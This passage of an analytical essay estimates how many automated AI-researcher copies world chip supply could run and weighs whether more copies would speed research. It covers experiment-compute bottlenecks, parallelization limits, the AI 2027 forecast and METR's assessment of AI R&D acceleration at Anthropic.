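The stock has grown faster than Dean expected, from a lower starting point. It tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, while Dean expected it to slightly more than double. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts average growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year, and Li's more recent figure is 2.6-fold. At Li's rate, the stock would reach 39 million by the end of 2026, almost exactly Dean's forecast. At 3.3-fold, it would reach 50 million. Google shipped 2 million H100-equivalents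 of its TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, as much as Dean estimates the whole world produced in 2023.

The forecast for the leading company also looks reasonable. Dean expects it to use about 10 gigawatts of power by December 2027, and OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. He expects the company's spending on computing to grow 2.4-fold a year, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's grows threefold and Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion, which is what Dean expected the leader to spend that year.

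The growth in agent capacity that Li measured also supports his idea that hardware's ability to run models would improve faster than its processing power. The weak points are the 6 percent and the custom chip's performance, not the supply of chips.

Li and Bye estimate that 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents could run worldwide, which offers a check on the number of copies. They converted the memory shipments into a number of Nvidia GB300 chips, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. An agent here is one continuously running session of the kind of model used in coding tools such as Claude Code. Dean's 1 percent of the world's chips would run 330,000 to 1.7 million agents.

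The result depends heavily on the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives 30 to 60 million agents for Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open one. One percent would be 300,000 to 600,000 agents for Claude Fable 5 and 19 million for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude Fable 5, the more expensive model, is probably the better guide to the first automated researcher, since even the best current models can't yet do the job. Stewart reports that the answer is "not yet" on InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether AI can automate AI research.

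The range of 300,000 to 600,000 agents matches Dean's range of copies by coincidence, and the two are comparable only if the agents are as fast as his copies. They are probably slower. Artificial Analysis measures how many agents a megawatt of hardware can support at three speeds, chosen to match services on the market. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, those speeds are 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second, while Dean's slowest copies write 230.

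If the Fable 5 agents run at 60 tokens a second, one percent of the world's chip supply would produce 18 to 36 million tokens a second. That is enough for 42,000 to 84,000 copies at the 430 tokens a second Dean expects in late 2027. To run his 600,000 copies, the company would need 7 to 14 times as much output from the same share of chips. That increase would have to come from Dean's custom chips and much smaller model.

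## Whether more copies would mean faster research

Both forecasts count copies of a model that can do a researcher's entire job. If the model could do only nine tenths of it, people would have to do the rest, and their pace would hold back the copies. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for this limit. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and L people do the others, research capacity can't exceed

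L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

however many chips the AI has. Here σ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. With α at 90 percent and σ at 0.5, unlimited copies would make a research staff at most 100 times as productive. If extra work on one task can't make up for another at all, the limit is 10.

Epoch AI's InnovationEval showed that current models still leave part of the job to people. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the *AI 2027* scenario with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. The measure was the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80 percent of the time. The scenario's figure is more than 110 times the actual figure at both companies.

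The rest of the job may not take long to automate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Aschenbrenner allows a couple of years for the last part. In the meantime, he expects systems that can do more than 90 percent of the job to speed up research at least threefold.

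### Sharing the chips for experiments

Copies that could do the whole job would still need chips to test their ideas. Running more copies doesn't add chips, so each copy gets a smaller share. Dean estimates that OpenAI used about 10,000 H100s for experiments in 2024 and assumes it had 1,000 employees, or ten chips per employee. In early 2027, the leading company in his projection has about 1 million H100-equivalents for experiments and, if people think at 10 tokens a second, 7 million human-equivalents, or one chip for every seven human-equivalents.

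Aschenbrenner thinks limited computing power for experiments is probably the most important bottleneck. He expects a million times more research effort to speed up progress tenfold, and even that would require his automated researchers to get ten times as much out of the same chips.

Aschenbrenner thinks they could do so partly by wasting less computing power. Colleagues at AI laboratories agreed with him that most projects could get by with a third to a tenth of the computing power if researchers avoided bugs and ran only the most informative experiments. The automated researchers could also run smaller experiments. Training the original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, took eight chips and a few days. He expects the training clusters of the time to be able to run 100,000 experiments a year at the scale of GPT-4.

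That is still only one a year for every thousand of his 100 million human-equivalents, so they would spend most of their time thinking. An intern at a leading laboratory told Aschenbrenner that a senior researcher kept turning down proposed experiments because the results were predictable. Automated researchers who had read the entire literature and every past result might predict results even better. Any efficiency gains they found would also let them run more experiments.

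A tenfold gain seems plausible, since a saving at the top of the 3-to-10 range would be enough by itself. But the range comes from informal conversations, and good intuition about small experiments may not carry over to the large ones that laboratories use to confirm an idea before a major training run.

Aschenbrenner credits his friend James Bradbury with the most compelling counterargument. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people in the laboratories account for most of the progress at the frontier. Bradbury's explanation is that the academics don't have enough computing power. If he is right, even a large number of researchers would contribute little without enough computing power.

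Aschenbrenner replies that only a few thousand academics are comparable to laboratory staff, and that until recently most of them didn't work on language models. Those who did lacked the laboratories' unpublished knowledge, so they often compared their ideas with badly tuned baselines. He also mentions a rumor that Google DeepMind had far more experiment compute than OpenAI, yet didn't seem to be progressing much faster.

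These replies weaken Bradbury's argument without refuting it. Copies inside a laboratory would have all its code and results, so they wouldn't share most of the academics' disadvantages. But they would also be short of chips, and the academics' experience doesn't show how much of their difficulty came from that shortage. The DeepMind example doesn't settle much either, because a company with more chips could fall behind for many reasons.

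A formula makes it easier to see what is at stake. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses one that economists often apply to two inputs that depend on each other:

pace of progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Compute here means experiment compute, and both inputs are multiples of today's level. The further ρ is below zero, the less one input can replace the other. When ρ is −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would make software progress only about 30 times faster. Weighting the two inputs equally reproduces this ceiling. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes the simpler Cobb-Douglas function, in which the pace grows with the square root of labor and has no ceiling. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses this version. The table shows what each version predicts if experiment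 compute stays the same.

| Increase in research labor | Pace when ρ is −0.2 | Pace under Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.8x | 3.2x |
| 1,000-fold | 10x | 32x |
| 1 million-fold | 24x | 1,000x |
| Unlimited | 32x | no limit |

Aschenbrenner's tenfold speedup from a million times the effort is more cautious than either column, and corresponds to a ρ of about −0.3.

When ρ is −0.2, an error in the estimated size of the workforce matters surprisingly little. Going from 300 researchers to 100 million human-equivalents would speed up progress by a factor of about 22. If an hour of human work took 1 million tokens, Aschenbrenner's chips would support only 500,000 human-equivalents, but progress would still speed up by a factor of about 12.

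Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Aschenbrenner replies that algorithms became roughly 100 times more efficient over four years, while research effort at a leading laboratory grew perhaps tenfold. Another hundredfold gain would let the laboratory run 100 times as many automated researchers, when it might need only ten times as many to maintain the pace. But this calculation attributes all the progress to researchers. Laboratories also got many more chips, and Dean's figures imply that OpenAI's spending on computing rose 11- to 22-fold between 2022 and 2024. If the extra experiments run on those chips produced much of the progress, adding researchers alone would sustain less of it.

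### How AI 2027 allows for the shortage

Dean accounts for the shortage of experiments by giving the automated researchers only 6 percent of the company's chips, while raising the share for experiments from 4 percent in 2024 to 14 percent in early 2027 and 35 percent by the end of that year.

His forecast also includes a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than with human researchers alone.

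| 2027 | Text written by all copies (first quarter = 1) | Chips for experiments (H100-equivalents) | Research ability | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 1 | 1 million | Superhuman coder | 4x |
| Second quarter | 1.7 | 1.9 million | Superhuman coder | 10x |
| Third quarter | 2.6 | 3.4 million | Superhuman AI researcher | 50x |
| Fourth quarter | 3.7 | 5.3 million | Artificial superintelligence | 2,000x |

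During the year the multiplier rises 500-fold, while the copies' total output rises 3.7-fold and the chips for experiments about fivefold. Even if research sped up in full proportion to the chips, better researchers would have to account for the remaining factor of nearly 100. This is clearest in the last quarter, when the multiplier rises 40-fold but the copies produce only 1.4 times as much text. *AI 2027* therefore depends much less than Aschenbrenner's argument on the number of copies. Doubling or halving Dean's 6 percent would leave most of the projected acceleration in place.

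The evidence for such large gains from ability is thin. The multipliers come from AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, which since December 2025 has carried a disclaimer that it relies substantially on intuitive judgment. Its dates for the 2,000x stage range from June 2027 to after 2100.

### Work that has to wait

Even with enough chips for everyone, a million researchers might not find a million useful things to do at once. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least make everything twice, but a second team that makes the same discovery adds almost nothing. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, argues that standard models of research ignore this. They assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell adds a cap:

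effective research input = the smaller of (raw research input, parallelization technology)

Parallelization technology is anything that helps researchers divide up work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. One example is Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of agents.

Whether automated research keeps accelerating then depends on how fast the cap rises. If the cap rises at least as fast as the effective research input, the usual prediction of explosive growth still holds. If it rises more slowly than the input but faster than the technology being improved, growth still explodes, but less quickly. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

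In AI research, part of the problem is that many calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments side by side, but each experiment still has to go through its steps in order. A laboratory couldn't avoid the wait by trying every possible combination of parameter values at once, because a model with 10 trillion parameters has 2 to the power of 10 trillion combinations even if each parameter is a single bit.

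Coordination is the other difficulty. Copies of one model tend to share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. But copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell thinks switching to automated researchers could therefore bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together.

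This is a reason to prefer Dean's fast copies to a much larger number of slow ones. A copy working at 20x finishes a long chain of reasoning in a twentieth of the time, which no number of extra copies at normal speed can match. Running fewer, faster copies produces less text in total but could still produce more useful research. Dean expects companies to move slightly further towards speed in 2028 as additional copies contribute less. Faster thinking wouldn't shorten a training run that takes months, though. Aschenbrenner's solution is to do only a handful of large runs a year and build more improvements into each.

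### What happened at Anthropic

Some evidence on how AI labor affects progress comes from inside a leading laboratory. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, doing the work of roughly two and a half full-time employees. The staff reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

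The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

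*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the result may not carry over to messier work.

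Outsiders can't check the most important parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its authors found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, points out that they also cover the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

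The public data allow another explanation. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's pace of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's doubling in late 2025 could be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later. METR also thinks that causes other than AI assistance probably influenced the late 2025 acceleration. The disagreement is about why the faster pace has lasted, and the redacted evidence bears on that question.

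If METR is right, research labor must increase much more than progress does. Cotra starts from a doubling in the rate of progress and works backwards to the labor it would require. Training compute also contributes to progress but didn't cause the acceleration, so algorithms must be improving 2 to 3 times as fast. Under a Cobb-Douglas model, that takes 4 to 9 times as much labor. Cotra raises the figure to about 10 because each further improvement takes more work to find. Anthropic's employees informally report an uplift of about 12 times.

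This makes it plausible that AI labor can speed up research at a real company with a limited supply of chips, but it is weak evidence about the effect of millions of copies. The two formulas predict almost the same pace for a tenfold increase in labor, 2.8x and 3.2x, so Anthropic's experience fits both. Their predictions for a million-fold increase differ by a factor of 40.

The uplift also doesn't measure the value of extra copies. Cotra compares it to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. Trammell proposes testing the value of extra copies more directly by having larger and larger groups of agents spend a fixed time on the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train. The results would show how many agents can work together before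 extra ones mostly duplicate each other's work, and how much better coordination tools can raise that number.
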